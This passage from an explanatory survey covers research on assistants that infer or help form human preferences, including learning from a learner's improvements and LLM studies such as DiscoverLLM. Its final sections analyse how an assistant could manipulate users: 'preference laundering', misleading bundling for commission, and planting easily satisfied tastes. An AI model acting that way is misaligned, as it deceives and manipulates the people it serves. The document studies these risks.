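All these people were simulated by programs following simple rules, and real learners may behave differently. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates one complication, a person who is too reluctant to take risks. The assistant knew exactly how she was biased and could see which kind of reward she received, but not how much she valued it. When the riskier option was better, her average total reward rose from 82.0 to 84.1 with the assistant's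 help, but the improvement was not statistically significant. An unbiased learner averaged 100.4.

### Learning from someone's improvement

Watching someone learn can be more informative than watching an expert, because a learner's corrected mistakes also show what to avoid. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, use this idea to infer rewards from successive improvements in behaviour. They assume that a learner with policy π₁, which gives the probability of each act in each situation, changes to

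$$\pi_2(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q_1(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where Q₁(s, a) is the long-run value of doing a in situation s and then carrying on as before, and α sets how random the choices are. An observer who knows both policies can then calculate a reward function that explains the change:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)+\alpha\gamma\,E_{s'}\bigl[D(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s'))\bigr].$$

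Here γ is the weight on the future, and D measures how much the learner's behaviour has changed in the next situation, s′. The recovered function may differ from the true one, but it has the same best policy.

In a small grid world, the learner scored −19.7 by moving at random and 0.72 after one improvement. The observer inferred a reward function from those two policies and used it to score 5.68, the maximum. Jacq and colleagues also tested four simulated robots, showing the observer only samples of the learner's behaviour. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 with three of the robots but −0.99 with the fourth. That robot often fell over early in training, and the observer may have wrongly inferred that falling was rewarding.

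*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that what an observer can infer about a person's preferences depends on how the person learns. Suppose the observer knows only that Ana's average regret per dinner falls to zero. The observer can identify a dish that is as good as any other by predicting that she will order the same dish as last time, but may learn nothing about the rest of the menu. If she always orders curry, she might love it and dislike everything else, or she might like every dish equally.

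If Ana instead makes noisily rational choices based on estimates that become accurate over time, the assistant can infer from her mistakes how strong her preferences are. When β is 1 and she orders curry 73% of the time and stew 27%, the curry's value to her exceeds the stew's by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. This helps when the curry runs out and the assistant has to choose among the other dishes. Unlike Chan and colleagues' assistant, this one observes Ana but can't influence what she tries.

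### Questions she can't answer yet

An assistant that can talk can help in more ways than by choosing what a person tries. *DiscoverLLM* and *Beyond expert users*, both from 2026, study language models that help people who can't yet say what they want.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, distinguish three kinds of product feature. A shopper can state her preference about price if asked. She may need to see some sweaters before she knows which neckline she likes, and she may need an explanation before she can choose between two fabrics. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation.

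Saracay and colleagues also tested five language models on simulated shoppers, each looking for an item that a real person had bought or rated highly. Each shopper chose from the model's five recommendations, using only the preferences she had formed during the conversation. No model led shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time for clothes, films or books. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given all the preferences from the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time, but after a conversation its shoppers chose that item only 27.6% of the time. The models asked many questions, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

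*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains models to help people form their preferences. A simulated user might know that she wants a poem about an animal but not that she wants one about a cat. Asking her "what kind of animal?" doesn't help, but a draft about a dog may lead her to realise that she wants the poem to be about a pet. The model earns a point for each new preference she discovers and loses up to a point if its answer is too long. In the creative-writing test, this training raised one model's score for discovered preferences from 39.0% to 45.2% and shortened its answers by about a third.

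The evidence from real people is weaker. Kim and colleagues asked 75 people to each write a short text with one of three models. With the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original with instructions to help users explore. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

Chan and colleagues' assistant has to work out how a person learns from rewards. The assistants in these two projects also have to judge which question, example or explanation would help her learn.

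### Discovering preferences or shaping them

An assistant that guides what Ana tries may also influence what she ends up wanting. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's preferences towards its own objectives while seeming to serve their wishes.

Even if Ana's tastes are fixed, the assistant can affect what she believes about them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a provider that decides which goods a consumer experiences. The consumer learns most when she tries one good at a time, while bundles can preserve or worsen her misunderstandings. For example, if the curry always comes with a dessert Ana loves, she may overestimate how much she likes curry. An assistant that earns a commission on curry has a reason to mislead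 her this way, but one whose payoff is her actual enjoyment does not.

The problem is harder if trying things changes Ana's tastes. Suppose that whichever dish she eats at her first ten dinners becomes her favourite. An assistant that serves curry at those dinners will find that she prefers curry, and one that serves stew will find that she prefers stew. Each will predict her later requests correctly, and she will be satisfied either way. If the assistant's goal is to satisfy whatever tastes she ends up with, it has a reason to give her the tastes that are easiest to satisfy.

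Tests with simulated users can't detect whether an assistant has given someone a new preference, because the right answer is fixed before the conversation starts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how people discover their preferences, not how they construct them. They found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of their 75 real conversations, but an assistant can also give someone a new preference without reversing an old one. If an assistant were rewarded for every new preference a real person expressed, it would be rewarded equally for the ones it had planted.

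The best reply to the objection is that leaving Ana alone isn't neutral either. She gave up on the curry after one bad dinner, and the layout of a menu or a friend's remark could have affected her just as much. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that any design influences what people can learn to do and come to want, so designers are responsible for how preferences form as well as for the results. On this view, an assistant that helps Ana try a wide range of dishes may leave her freer than she would be without it.

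This reply shows that some influence is unavoidable, but not that every kind is acceptable. Designers could test whether the assistant shapes people's tastes by having it introduce the dishes to each person in a random order. If people's tastes are fixed and they try every dish often enough, the order shouldn't affect which one they end up preferring. A lasting difference between groups given different orders would suggest that the assistant is changing their tastes, but it would not show which tastes are better for them.

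There is also no agreed goal to give an assistant that can influence a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight natural definitions of what an aligned system should do in this situation. Each may either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. This matters little if the assistant only affects whether Ana prefers curry or stew, but much more if it helps her choose a career, because she might come to approve of whichever one it steered her towards. For a choice like that, the assistant should probably describe the options and let her decide which to explore, even if she learns more slowly.
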